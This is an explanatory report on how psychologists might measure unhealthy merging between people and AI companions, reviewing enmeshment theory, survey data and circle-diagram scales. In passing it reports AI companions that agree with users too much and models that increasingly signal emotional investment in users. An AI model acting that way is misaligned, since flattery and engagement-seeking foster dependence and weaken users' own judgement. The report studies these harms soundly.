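# Measuring unhealthy self-other merging in relationships with AI companions

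## What it means to merge with another, and why it matters for AI companions

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. For some users, the relationship is a comfort and little more. Others become distressed when they lose access to it, see less of other people, or stop trusting their own judgement. Psychologists have studied similar patterns between people for decades and have built short questionnaires to measure how far one person merges with another. Researchers have begun to give such questionnaires to people with AI companions. The questionnaires draw on two traditions, family therapy and research on couples, which disagree about whether merging is good.

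### Self-expansion: a partner as part of the self

Arthur and Elaine Aron proposed the self-expansion model in 1986. Aron and Tomlinson (2026), in *Self-Expansion Activities with a Partner as One Path to Well-Being*, restate its premise that people have evolved two primary motivations, to survive and to expand the self by gaining things such as knowledge, abilities and status. Close relationships are a major way to expand the self. According to Branand, Mashek and Aron (2019), in *Pair-Bonding as Inclusion of Other in the Self*, partners come to experience each other's resources, perspectives and identities as partly their own. For example, a woman whose partner speaks fluent Portuguese may plan a move to Lisbon as though she spoke it herself (a resource), judge her job by his standards (a perspective), and feel stung by a joke about his hometown (an identity).

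The Arons call this inclusion of other in the self. Self-other overlap is the extent of that inclusion. In this report, "merging" means a high degree of overlap, whether healthy or not. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, a single question that people answer by choosing one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles.

Overlap also shows up in tasks that do not ask about closeness. In one task that Branand and colleagues describe, people decide whether a trait applies to them, and they answer more slowly when someone they have included in the self differs from them on that trait. In another, people rate how well adjectives describe several people, including themselves, and later try to recall which adjective they rated for whom. They confuse themselves with close others more often than with people they are not close to. People with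 more overlap also use more plural pronouns. These findings suggest that the circles capture more than a figure of speech, though they do not prove that the self literally takes in another person.

Fairly ordinary behaviour can increase the overlap between self and other. It grows when strangers take turns disclosing gradually more about themselves, and humour and shared exciting activities also seem to help. *Manipulation of Self-Expansion Alters Responses to Attractive Alternative Partners* describes the rapid expansion at the start of a relationship as a source of pleasure, arousal and excitement, which can decline as the partner becomes predictable.

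Self-expansion researchers mostly report benefits. People with high overlap tend to celebrate a partner's success when they might otherwise feel threatened by it, and they keep a good opinion of the partner when reminded of the partner's shortcomings. But researchers have also found costs. When one spouse had worse knee pain during the day, the other slept worse that night, especially in closer couples. Men who endorsed a culture of honour and felt very close to their partner responded most aggressively to a hypothetical moral violation. After a break-up, people who had taken on a partner's attributes that conflicted with their own beliefs could end up less sure of who they were. In interviews that Aron and Tomlinson cite, around 20% of the growth people attributed to a relationship was both positive and negative.

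A high overlap score, which a respondent gets by picking two heavily overlapping circles, doesn't measure which traits the person has gained or lost in the relationship, or whether one partner's identity dominates. A partner can add good or bad traits to someone's picture of themselves, and can also remove either. Losing good traits is called self-contraction, and it is associated with falling satisfaction and commitment. In a separate line of research, people who saw their couple identity as an equal blend of both partners handled conflict more constructively than people who saw one partner's identity as dominant.

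### Differentiation and enmeshment: when boundaries fail

Murray Bowen, an American psychiatrist and family therapist, began to develop his theory in the 1950s while studying parents who lived with an adult child with schizophrenia. He treated the family as a single emotional unit and argued that its members differ in what he called differentiation of self, the capacity to stay close to others while keeping one's own feelings, judgements and positions. Someone with little of it tends to absorb the family's anxiety and either go along with the others to keep the peace or break off contact. In Bowen's theory, distance is therefore not proof of health, and a well-differentiated person can be very close to someone and still say no to them.

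Salvador Minuchin, another founder of family therapy, introduced the term enmeshment for families whose internal boundaries have blurred, so that members' concern for one another hinders their independent development. The standard example is a child so preoccupied with a parent's needs that the child can no longer direct their own life, and may know the parent's feelings better than their own. Critics have objected that the label can make normal closeness seem like an illness, particularly among women and in less individualistic cultures. From here on, enmeshment means merging in which a person loses the ability to feel, judge or act independently of the other.

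Self-expansion researchers mostly treat overlap as good, and family therapists treat the loss of boundaries as bad. They probably disagree partly because the researchers studied couples who volunteered for research on love and shared activities, while the therapists studied families in which someone was seriously ill. But it is also unclear what kind of thing merging is, and the answer determines how to measure it. If harm begins above some level of overlap, a single overlap score with a cut-off could detect it. If overlap and loss of self are separate things, a person can have a great deal of overlap without any loss of self, so a tester would have to measure the state of the self as well.

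Self-expansion theory doesn't require the other to be human. Researchers had already adapted the overlapping circles to groups, communities and nature before *Beyond Overlap*, a 2026 paper, extended them to AI with its own scale. Its argument, which closely follows the Arons', is that when something outside a person keeps helping them reach goals and gain abilities, they begin to treat it as partly their own. A good AI model helps people in this way, whether or not they feel anything for it.

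### What counts as an AI companion, and how many people have one

The most obvious AI companions are dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets users design and name an avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and it had over 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). But a product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the system, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant.

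People often develop a companionship with AI without looking for one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare this to becoming friends with a coworker. A user asks an AI for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague it is addressed to, gets a warm reply, and next time starts with the venting. A study that recruited only from companion apps would miss these users, who are probably the larger group. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults about their social and emotional use of AI before they began a four-week trial. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of that use, and AI designed for companionship accounted for 5%. This report therefore defines AI companions by the user's relationship with the AI, and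 includes both kinds of product.

Estimates of how common such relationships are depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks the answers down by purpose. Elon University's May survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to amusement. The broadest figures for younger people come from a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

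| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven social, emotional or entertainment uses in six months | 27% |
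| Gault, on Gallup's study | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries, 2026 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, 2025 paper | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |

Most of the gap between the two American surveys' figures, 4% and 27%, comes from the wording. Two-thirds of the people in the Elon group had used AI to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to it for companionship when lonely. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship. Likewise, 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 9% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for emotional support. Around one US adult in twenty therefore seems to use AI for company, and one in ten for emotional support. Use for emotional support is higher among adults under 30, at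 one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Figures for children should be read with even more caution. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers all kinds of chatbots, so its headline figure is weak evidence about relationships. Only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who had used AI enjoyed it "a lot".

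Most of the people in the Elon group also seem lightly attached. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% said they would not miss it at all and 24% said they would miss it a lot. Their AI was a friend to 31%, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. Any test for harm therefore has to find what is probably a small group inside a much larger one. Loneliness alone will not identify that small group. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not determine whether lonely people turn to AI or whether something else explains the link.

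### How a companion differs from a human partner

Both traditions grew up around relationships between people, and an AI companion breaks several of their assumptions.

An AI companion is always available, while friends sleep, work and get tired of hearing about the same problem. Manoli and colleagues found that users of both ChatGPT and Replika valued this constant availability and the AI's "inexhaustible tolerance". Shi and colleagues argue that such reliability makes people more likely to confide in AI later. They cite a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while the preferences of those assigned to non-personal topics barely changed. These are stated preferences, and people may act differently.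 Still, the shift occurred with an ordinary assistant that had not been instructed to be supportive.

AI companions also seldom disagree with their users. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their AI at times agrees with them too much. This complicates measuring differentiation, which in Bowen's sense involves holding a position while someone close pushes against it, because a companion that goes along with everything hardly pushes. In the same survey, 74% said they were true to themselves when interacting with AI. Some of them surely are, but a user could sincerely give that answer even if the relationship had never tested their sense of self.

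An AI companion has few needs of its own. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center said that "AI doesn't get self-worth from how I feel about it." Minuchin describes the enmeshed child as absorbed in a parent's needs, so questions about carrying another person's feelings may fit AI companions poorly. They may still partly apply, because some models simulate emotion and signal a personal investment in the user. Kirk and colleagues call such models relationship-seeking. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of this behaviour and found that the average rose by about one point a year.

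Many assistants adapt to their users by remembering what they are told, and users also shape them deliberately. In the Elon group, 28% had given their AI instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. One person quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) wrote that the AI was "completely aware of who I am". In self-expansion theory, part of what a human partner contributes is a different point of view, and a system that has adjusted to its user may instead repeat the user's own views in better wording. But it also has a great deal of knowledge that the user lacks, and 73% of the Elon group found AI helpful for considering new ideas. A high overlap score could therefore reflect either real growth or the repetition of views the user already held.

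Finally, a company owns the AI companion and can change or withdraw it. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, then responded to widespread complaints by restoring it for a time and making its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". Human partners also leave and die, but no third party can alter thousands of them on the same day. A user who has built part of their identity around a companion depends on company decisions they have no say in.

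Two people might choose the same pair of heavily overlapping circles to describe their relationship with an AI companion. One talks to it most evenings, argues with it about politics, and would be sorry to lose it. The other no longer messages a friend or settles on an opinion without asking it first. Both have merged with their companions in the Arons' sense, but only the second has lost anything that would worry Bowen or Minuchin. Can a merging scale be used to distinguish between them?

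## Deciding what counts as unhealthy merging

Ruth and Colin, two fictional users, both choose the sixth of the seven pairs of circles. Ruth argues with her companion about politics and tells it when she thinks it is wrong. She sees friends every week, and when she recently went walking for a week without a phone signal, she missed her companion a little. Colin no longer settles on an opinion alone. He asks his companion before he answers his sister's texts, before he buys a coat, and sometimes before he can say whether he is angry. When the service went down one afternoon, he panicked and kept reloading the page until it came back.

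A tester who equated unhealthy merging with high overlap would flag both of them, and probably many people who are doing fine. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially into five groups, according to how they related to it. The most merged group, about 30 people, averaged 5.69 on the seven-point circles. It was also the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the group with no overlap, so the tester would flag the least lonely group first. Colin might not feel lonely either, and the study is only weak evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness, because the grouping explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness and the survey took place at a single time.

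Using an existing questionnaire for AI "dependence" or "addiction" doesn't settle what counts as unhealthy merging, because researchers use those words for very different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. One described AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year called addiction much more severe than dependency. A study of "reliance" was about emotional bonds, and a study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Some scales may also fail to separate emotional from functional dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, so someone who needs ChatGPT to write reports could score the same as someone who needs it to calm down.

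A definition of unhealthy merging has to separate the bond from its consequences before anyone chooses a scale. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on problems of attachment to AI, warns that defining unhealthy merging by the harm it does would be circular. If impairment is part of the definition, a study that uses the same questions to show that the condition goes with impairment has found nothing.

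### Closeness and intrusion

Family therapists have often treated enmeshment as an excess of closeness. David Olson's circumplex model, for example, puts it at the top of a single scale of family cohesion, with the healthiest families in the middle. If that were right, Ruth and Colin would have the same problem, because they feel equally close to their companions.

Robert-Jay Green and Paul Werner argued in 1996 that the word enmeshment had lumped together two separate processes, closeness-caregiving and intrusiveness. Closeness-caregiving includes warmth and nurturance. Intrusiveness is the blurring of boundaries, as when one partner tells the other what the other really feels. Werner, Green and colleagues (2001), in *Beyond Enmeshment*, tested the idea by giving a questionnaire to both spouses in 264 couples and using factor analysis to find which questions people tended to answer alike.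 The questions about warmth and the questions about boundaries fell on different dimensions, which would not be expected if enmeshment were just extreme closeness. Fanjoux-Cohen, Mouly-Bandini and colleagues (1998), in *Rethinking marital enmeshment*, had already found the same split among 61 French couples.

Green and Werner worked on both studies, which used their own questionnaire, but other researchers reached similar conclusions about families. Barber and Buehler, also in 1996, argued that cohesion and enmeshment are different things with different effects, and linked enmeshment to both emotional and behavioural problems in adolescents. *Cohesion and enmeshment revisited* (2006) compared 124 Italian and 109 British adolescents near the end of school. Cohesion and enmeshment were distinguishable in both countries. They were unrelated in Britain, but in Italy more cohesive families also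 tended to be more enmeshed. Cohesion was associated with better well-being in both countries, and enmeshment with worse well-being only in Britain.

A tester clearly can't use closeness as a measure of enmeshment. The Italian result suggests that blurred boundaries don't hurt everyone, at least where people expect them, so a tester who finds them still has to check separately for harm.

Some early evidence suggests a similar split among AI users. Lakhan describes a 15-item scale of attachment to AI that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It measures emotional closeness, moral regard for the AI, and social substitution, which means using AI in place of human contact. Loneliness was associated with social substitution but not with overall attachment.

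Intrusiveness has to be adapted before it can be measured in relationships with AI companions. An intrusive spouse interferes uninvited, whereas Colin asks his companion to tell him what he feels. A test for AI companions therefore mainly needs to check whether the user still keeps a position of their own. The tester can question only the human, but this may be less of a limitation than it seems. In most areas that Werner and colleagues measured, the two spouses' behaviours did not group together, so even in marriages much of this behaviour may belong to one person.

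### What the self gains and loses

*You make me a better/worse person* (Mattingly, Lewandowski and McIntyre, 2014) describes four processes by which a relationship can change how someone sees themselves. The processes differ along two independent dimensions: direction (whether the self gains or loses content) and valence (whether that content is good or bad).

| Process | Change in the self | Example in a companion user |
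|---|---|---|
| Self-expansion | Gains something good | Rehearses hard conversations with the companion and becomes able to ask for a pay rise |
| Self-pruning | Loses something bad | Talks to the companion in the evenings instead of drinking |
| Self-contraction | Loses something good | Used to organise things for a group of friends, and no longer does |
| Self-adulteration | Gains something bad | Gets used to constant agreement and becomes short with people who disagree |

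Some real users describe changes like these. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 50-year-old woman who said that Replika had helped her build the self-respect she had long struggled for in her romantic relationship. Others used a chatbot to change behaviour they had failed to change alone. About a third of the users reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. This shame would probably count as self-adulteration, since Mattingly, in *How Your Relationships Shape You*, includes negative emotions caused by a relationship in that category.

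In couples, expansion and pruning were associated with more love and better relationships, while contraction and adulteration predicted infidelity. Mattingly cautions that the causation could run the other way, because satisfied people may see their relationship as improving them. McIntyre, Mattingly and colleagues (2020) studied both members of couples and found that contraction and adulteration in one partner were related to the other partner's satisfaction, but expansion and pruning were not. This suggests that a human partner may notice and object when someone changes for the worse. An AI companion has no satisfaction that could fall, so a user who is changing for the worse might get no such warning from it.

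Measuring the four processes is more informative than using an overlap score, but it depends on people judging correctly how they have changed. Colin might well report self-expansion, because he feels calmer and better informed than before. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, points out that people who feel more capable are not necessarily better at assessing their capabilities. A tester would learn more by asking Colin to make a decision without help than by asking whether he has become more decisive.

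The processes also describe a change without explaining why it happens. According to *The Dyadic Universe Model*, a theory of romantic relationships, couples who at first discover new sides of themselves can later feel stuck if their time, attention and identity centre only on each other. If the same holds for AI companions, Ruth could end up like Colin without any change in her overlap score.

### Relationship, attachment or addiction

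Researchers also disagree about what kind of bond these users have. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) treats it as an actual relationship because the human and the machine both send, receive and interpret messages, each in its own way.

Others call the bond parasocial, a term for the one-sided intimacy that audiences feel with performers who don't know them. They point out that an AI companion has no experience or agency. The usual reply is that a companion answers the user, remembers earlier conversations and adapts its responses, which a television presenter can't do for a viewer. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) set out these positions in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* and prefer to call the bond "relationship-like".

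Their own study suggests the label makes little difference to whether people get hurt. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation, grief or distress. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common such feelings are. But a tester shouldn't assume that users are safe just because they know they are talking to an AI.

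Banks defines machine companionship as a connection that people value for its own sake and experience as positive. This is a reasonable definition of companionship, but a scale built on it isn't designed to find harm, and Colin would probably score high on it.

In attachment theory, attachment requires more than fondness. The other person serves as a safe haven in times of distress and as a secure base from which to engage with the world. According to Harvard D3, the researcher Julian De Freitas considers AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. Those qualities would make a companion a good safe haven, but Lakhan considers the evidence that AI companions also act as a secure base tentative. Ruth may have both, since she talks through a bad day with her companion and then goes out to see people. Colin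 gets comfort from his companion, but it doesn't seem to help him do anything without it.

Addiction is the third candidate. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, name escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and epistemic rabbit holes as the three types. Addiction fits Colin's behaviour during the outage fairly well, but it fits his habit of checking decisions less well, since that might take only a few minutes a day and never feel like a craving. When Dagnino and colleagues regrouped their 37 studies by what each had actually measured, they found that compulsive use, cognitive reliance and emotional dependence were separate categories, and Colin may have all three.

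The dispute matters more for treatment than for detection. A clinician would handle an addiction differently from a bereavement, but a tester can find out whether Colin can make decisions alone without knowing whether his companion should be seen as a partner, a performer or a drug.

### Merging with a mirror

A more basic objection is that people can't merge with something that mostly reflects them back, because including another in the self requires something separate from the self. If a companion largely repeats its user's opinions, a user who picks heavily overlapping circles may only be recognising themselves.

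Under self-expansion theory, merging doesn't require a second mind, although one version of this objection assumes it does. Users don't seem to require one either. Sahandi and Banks asked people whether their AI could feel things such as pleasure and fear, and none of the five groups scored above the midpoint of the scale. The most merged group averaged 3.94 out of 7. The researchers didn't include questions about planning or acting in this analysis, so some users may still see their companion as an agent of some kind.

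The other version is about content, and the reply to it is that AI companions are inaccurate mirrors. *AI-Mediated Self* found AI in the role of an "intimate mirror" in 54 of its 102 papers. Such systems reflect people's feelings and memories back to them, which shapes how people put their experiences into words. In one of the review's examples, an applicant gets help from AI with an essay and then finds that the result "does not sound like me". The essay might sound more confident than the applicant intended, or connect past experiences into a career story that the applicant doesn't recognise. This applicant noticed the difference, but someone who didn't might start telling the story as their own.

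The objection is still partly valid, since for some users a high overlap score may just mean "it thinks like me". But agreement can still weaken independence. If the companion approves nearly every decision Colin makes, he gains no new point of view and no practice in holding a view without approval.

*AI-Mediated Self* also places relations between AI and the self on a line from separated to merged, drawn as two circles that increasingly overlap. It describes four kinds of relation: AI as a bounded tool that stays outside a person's identity (69 papers), as a collaborative partner (88), as an intimate mirror (54), and as an extension that speaks or acts for the person (24). A paper could count towards several kinds. The framework sorts human-computer interaction research from 2013 to 2025, so the counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how people use AI. It isn't a questionnaire,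 and it is separate from the scale in *Beyond Overlap*, which uses similar circles.

Testers can use the line to describe the role an AI plays in someone's life. But Ruth and Colin both use their companions as intimate mirrors, so they would be at the same point on it. The review codes risks separately from these roles. The most common risk, which appears in 72 papers, is to people's agency and autonomy, and this is roughly where Ruth and Colin differ.

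### A working definition

A person's merging with an AI companion is unhealthy when all three of the following hold:

1. High overlap: the person experiences the companion as largely part of who they are, for instance by choosing one of the most overlapping pairs of circles.
2. Loss of an independent position: the person can no longer form, hold or act on feelings and judgements without the companion. They may be unable to disagree with it, make everyday decisions alone, or leave it for a few days.
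3. Harm: the person has lasting distress, loses control over their use, loses human contact or gives up their own judgement at a real cost, and the bond plausibly contributes.

The definition above draws heavily on Lakhan, who proposes separate measures for the strength of an attachment, the person's flexibility in adjusting it, and its consequences. Like Lakhan's framework, the definition is a proposal for researchers to test. One problem is that giving up one's judgement could count both as a lost position and as a harm. To avoid counting it twice, a tester should record as harm only its consequences, such as a missed rent payment or a friendship dropped on the companion's advice.

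Harm also depends on what other contact and support a person has. Lakhan notes that AI companions may be especially valuable to people with limited mobility or little access to support. A housebound person who talks to an AI all day may not have lost any human contact by doing so.

Some people who don't meet the definition may still need help. A manager who lets ChatGPT make every decision but feels no bond with it relies on it too much without having merged with it. A user may be unhappy only because they have more overlap than they want, which researchers call a closeness discrepancy. If a company deleted Ruth's companion, she might grieve for weeks. She would then have both high overlap and distress, but Lakhan argues that expected grief is not by itself evidence of a disorder.

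Colin clearly meets the first two parts. His panic during the outage is a reason to suspect the third, but one bad afternoon isn't lasting harm. A tester would need to know how he has been sleeping, whether his work has suffered, and when he last saw his sister.

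## Measuring overlap with circle diagrams

High overlap is the first part of the working definition and the easiest to measure. Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan published the IOS scale in 1992, and most people answer it in under a minute. Interpreting the answer takes more care, particularly when one circle stands for an AI.

### Giving and scoring the IOS scale

The scale has seven pairs of circles. In each pair, one circle stands for the respondent and the other for a specific person. The circles in the first pair don't overlap, and those in the seventh overlap heavily.

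The tester first has to decide who the other circle represents. In *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015) asked respondents to think of one person and type the initial of that person's first name. The survey then inserted the initial into its questions, and respondents picked the pair of circles that "best describes your relationship". This version labels the circles "You" and "X", while the 1992 original uses "Self" and "Other". Respondents could also decline to answer.

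The score is the number of the chosen pair of circles. SPARQtools' *Inclusion of Other in Self* (2022), an instruction sheet, labels a score of 1 "no overlap", 4 "equal overlap" and 7 "most overlap". A printable form, Good Medicine's *the inclusion of other in the self scale (ios)*, also lets people tick between two pictures, so a tester who uses it should decide beforehand whether to record half points.

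When the test is about an AI companion, the tester should write the companion's name in the second circle, because if the label is just "AI", each respondent has to decide whether the question is about one companion, every chatbot they have used, or technology in general. Users of a general assistant may need a fuller description, such as "the ChatGPT you talk to about your day".

### What the validation established

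Aron, Aron and Smollan tested the scale in two studies. People who took it twice, two weeks apart, gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.83 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Correlations with other measures of closeness ranged from 0.09 to 0.45, according to Baader, Starmer and colleagues (2024) in *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version*. According to the 1992 abstract, which Good Medicine reprints, scores had little to do with the wish to look good and predicted whether romantic relationships would still be intact three months later.

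Some of these correlations are low, perhaps because closeness has two dimensions. *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* notes that the 1992 work found feeling close and behaving close to be separate. The Relationship Closeness Inventory, a 69-item questionnaire, mostly covers behaviour. It asks how many hours two people spent alone together in the past week, which of 38 activities they shared, and how strongly one influences the other's plans. Many of these activities make little sense for an AI companion, but anyone can answer the circle measure.

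Gächter and colleagues ran the largest check of the original scale before the recent redesigns, recruiting 772 Americans online for three studies. In one study, 120 people rated either the person closest to them, a friend or an acquaintance. The average score was 5.2 for the closest person, 3.7 for a friend and 2.3 for an acquaintance, so the scale separates kinds of relationship well. In another, 452 people also completed six other measures of closeness, most of them much longer, which the researchers combined into an index of what the measures had in common. Scores on the circles correlated at 0.85 with that index, which is very high for a single question.

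The figure of 0.85 comes from mixing acquaintances, friends and intimates, which tends to raise correlations between measures. Among people who all rated the same kind of relationship, the correlation was lower, though still above 0.64, and a test that recruits only attached users is closer to that case. All six of the other measures were about closeness. Scores on the circles rose more steeply with love for the other person (0.79) than with liking (0.56), but Gächter and colleagues didn't test whether they rise when someone loses the ability to decide alone. The scale is well validated as a measure of felt closeness, and testers should use it only for that.

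### Finer scales and uneven steps

Seven options allow only coarse comparisons, especially among people who all feel close. Baader and colleagues built an eleven-step version, the IOS11, in which respondents move a slider to bring two circles together. It keeps the original endpoints and adds four steps. To compare results with older studies, a tester can convert the scores to a range of 1 to 7, with the new steps at 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 6.5.

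Baader and colleagues gave 751 people in Britain either the original or the eleven-step version, along with the longer closeness measures. The eleven-step version agreed with the longer measures significantly better than the original did on three of nine comparisons, including the combined index, and significantly worse on none. It also matched a two-question method that averages the circles with a rating of how readily someone would say "we" about themselves and the other person. The researchers did not check whether people give the same answer two weeks later, so the original still has better evidence of stability.

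Another flaw in the original drawings is that the overlap grows unevenly from pair to pair, although their designers wanted equal steps. In *Continuous inclusion of other in the self*, Beranek and Castillo (2024) measured the published circles and found that moving from the second pair to the third adds only 3.5 percentage points of overlap, while moving from the sixth to the seventh adds 19.7. The seventh pair overlaps by about 65%. Researchers treat all the steps as equal when they average scores.

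Beranek and Castillo redrew the circles with even steps and made a continuous version in which people drag one circle over the other. They gave both to 328 people, who rated a stranger they knew only from a card of survey answers. Of the 126 people who chose the second pair on the redrawn scale, 54 dragged the circles to almost no overlap on the continuous one. People seem reluctant to pick "no overlap" even when they feel almost none, so a score of 2 may indicate very little felt overlap.

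The continuous version produced 24 scores in the highest category, but 18 of them came from people who had chosen a lower pair of circles on the standard scale, five of them only one pair lower. The researchers suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Everyone had to practise first by dragging the circles together as far as they would go, and a few may have thought they had to do so again. This is a minor problem for a study of averages but a serious one for finding the most merged users, because many of the people flagged might only have misread the instructions. A slider for companion users should therefore come with a practice task that ends near the middle of the range.

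### A test that doesn't ask about closeness

Someone who is embarrassed about loving a chatbot can understate their closeness by picking circles that overlap less. The "me/not-me" task is harder to manipulate because it infers overlap from how fast people answer questions about themselves.

In the reaction-time task, people first rate how well each adjective on a list describes them and how well it describes someone else. Later the adjectives appear one at a time on a screen, and people press a key as fast as they can to indicate whether each one describes them. Suppose that Colin considers himself impatient and his companion patient. If he has included the companion in his sense of self, "patient" should be partly true of him and partly false, so he should answer more slowly than he would for a trait they share.

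The original evidence for this was weak. In the 1991 experiment, ten married participants rated themselves, their spouse and the entertainer Bill Cosby on 90 adjectives, as Zickfeld and Schubert (2016) recount in *Revisiting and Extending a Response Latency Measure*. The difference in speed was small, and a follow-up experiment failed to reproduce it.

Zickfeld and Schubert therefore ran a larger test and registered their predictions in advance. They showed each of 60 adjectives twice and analysed the answers of 339 Americans who were thinking of either someone close or a distant acquaintance. Answers took about a second, and were roughly 150 milliseconds faster when a trait fully matched the other person than when it fully mismatched. This effect was 74 milliseconds larger for close others than for distant ones, and was also larger among people who had chosen circles that overlapped more.

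The last finding is the most useful here because it links the circles to something people can't easily fake. But Zickfeld and Schubert also found a larger effect, which they hadn't predicted, when people judged the other person to be similar to themselves. So the task may measure similarity as well as inclusion. This problem is worse with AI companions, because a companion that has adapted to its user may share most of the traits on the list, leaving few mismatches to measure. Differences of this size are also easier to detect across hundreds of people than in one person. The task could help a research team check whether companion users' circles mean what they seem to, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether Colin needs help.

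### Actual and desired overlap

To measure a closeness discrepancy, the tester shows the circles twice. The respondent first picks the pair that describes the relationship now, then the pair they would like to describe it. The discrepancy is the actual score minus the desired score. Millisecond's testing software *Continuous Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS)* includes a version from 2007 that measures both actual and desired closeness.

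Ruth's actual score is 6 and she would like it to be 6, so her discrepancy is 0. Colin's actual score is also 6, but he would like a 4, so his discrepancy is 2. Only the second question distinguishes them, because they have the same score on the ordinary scale. A third user with an actual score of 3 who wants a 6 would have a discrepancy of −3. The tester should keep the minus sign, because wanting more closeness with a companion is a different problem from wanting less.

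The result depends heavily on what Colin wants, though. He feels calmer when his companion approves his decisions, so he might well choose a 6 both times. His discrepancy would then be 0 even though he can't buy a coat alone, so a 0 doesn't rule out a problem. A user who is doing fine may also have a positive discrepancy, wanting less closeness only because friends find the relationship odd. A positive discrepancy is still a good reason to ask someone what they would like to change, and the conversation is easier because the wish for change is their own.

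Subtracting scores also makes sense only if the steps between pairs are equal. On the original drawings, going from the sixth pair down to the fourth removes about 23 percentage points of overlap, while going from the third down to the first removes about 11, yet both count as a discrepancy of 2. The redrawn circles are a better choice for anyone who plans to subtract scores.

### The IAIS scale: four pictures of the self and AI

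Researchers have used the single question for AI as well as for people, but *Beyond Overlap*, by He, Lee and Yao of Peking University, argues that one picture question covers too little. Its Inclusion of AI in Self (IAIS) scale adapts four picture questions about people's connection with nature, replacing "self" and "nature" with "me" and "AI". Respondents are told to "Choose the image that best describes your relationship with AI" and answer with whatever comes to mind first. The score is the average of the four answers.

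| Picture | What changes between the options | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | How far the two circles overlap | How far AI is part of the self-concept |
| Distance | How far apart the circles are | How intimate and accessible AI feels |
| Centrality | Whether AI's circle sits at the edge or the centre | Whether AI belongs to the core of the self |
| Size | How large AI's circle is | How much significance and influence AI has |

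Before the main studies, seven experts rated the pictures for relevance and clarity, and ten people explained in interviews how they understood them. The interviewees mostly read the pictures as intended.

Three Chinese samples then completed the scale: 195 university students, 513 employees, and 240 students and employees who answered a second survey about 15 days later. In the first two samples, factor analysis showed that the four pictures measure one thing, with a single factor accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in the answers. The single-factor model fit the third sample less clearly, though the usual fit statistics are unreliable for such a short scale.

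Reliability was good. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale, was 0.82 for both the students and the employees, and 0.75 in the mixed sample. Two further groups of 30 people took the scale twice, two weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.79 and 0.83. These correlations are about the same as those for the single question in 1992, but groups of 30 are too small to estimate them precisely.

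Among the students, adding other pictures to the overlap picture raised the correlation with a measure of chatbot dependence from 0.36 to 0.45 and the correlation with attachment to AI from 0.30 to 0.39. The overlap picture alone explained 13% of the variation in dependence, and all four pictures together explained 21%. This is a real gain for perhaps a minute of extra work, but the pictures leave most of the variation in dependence unexplained.

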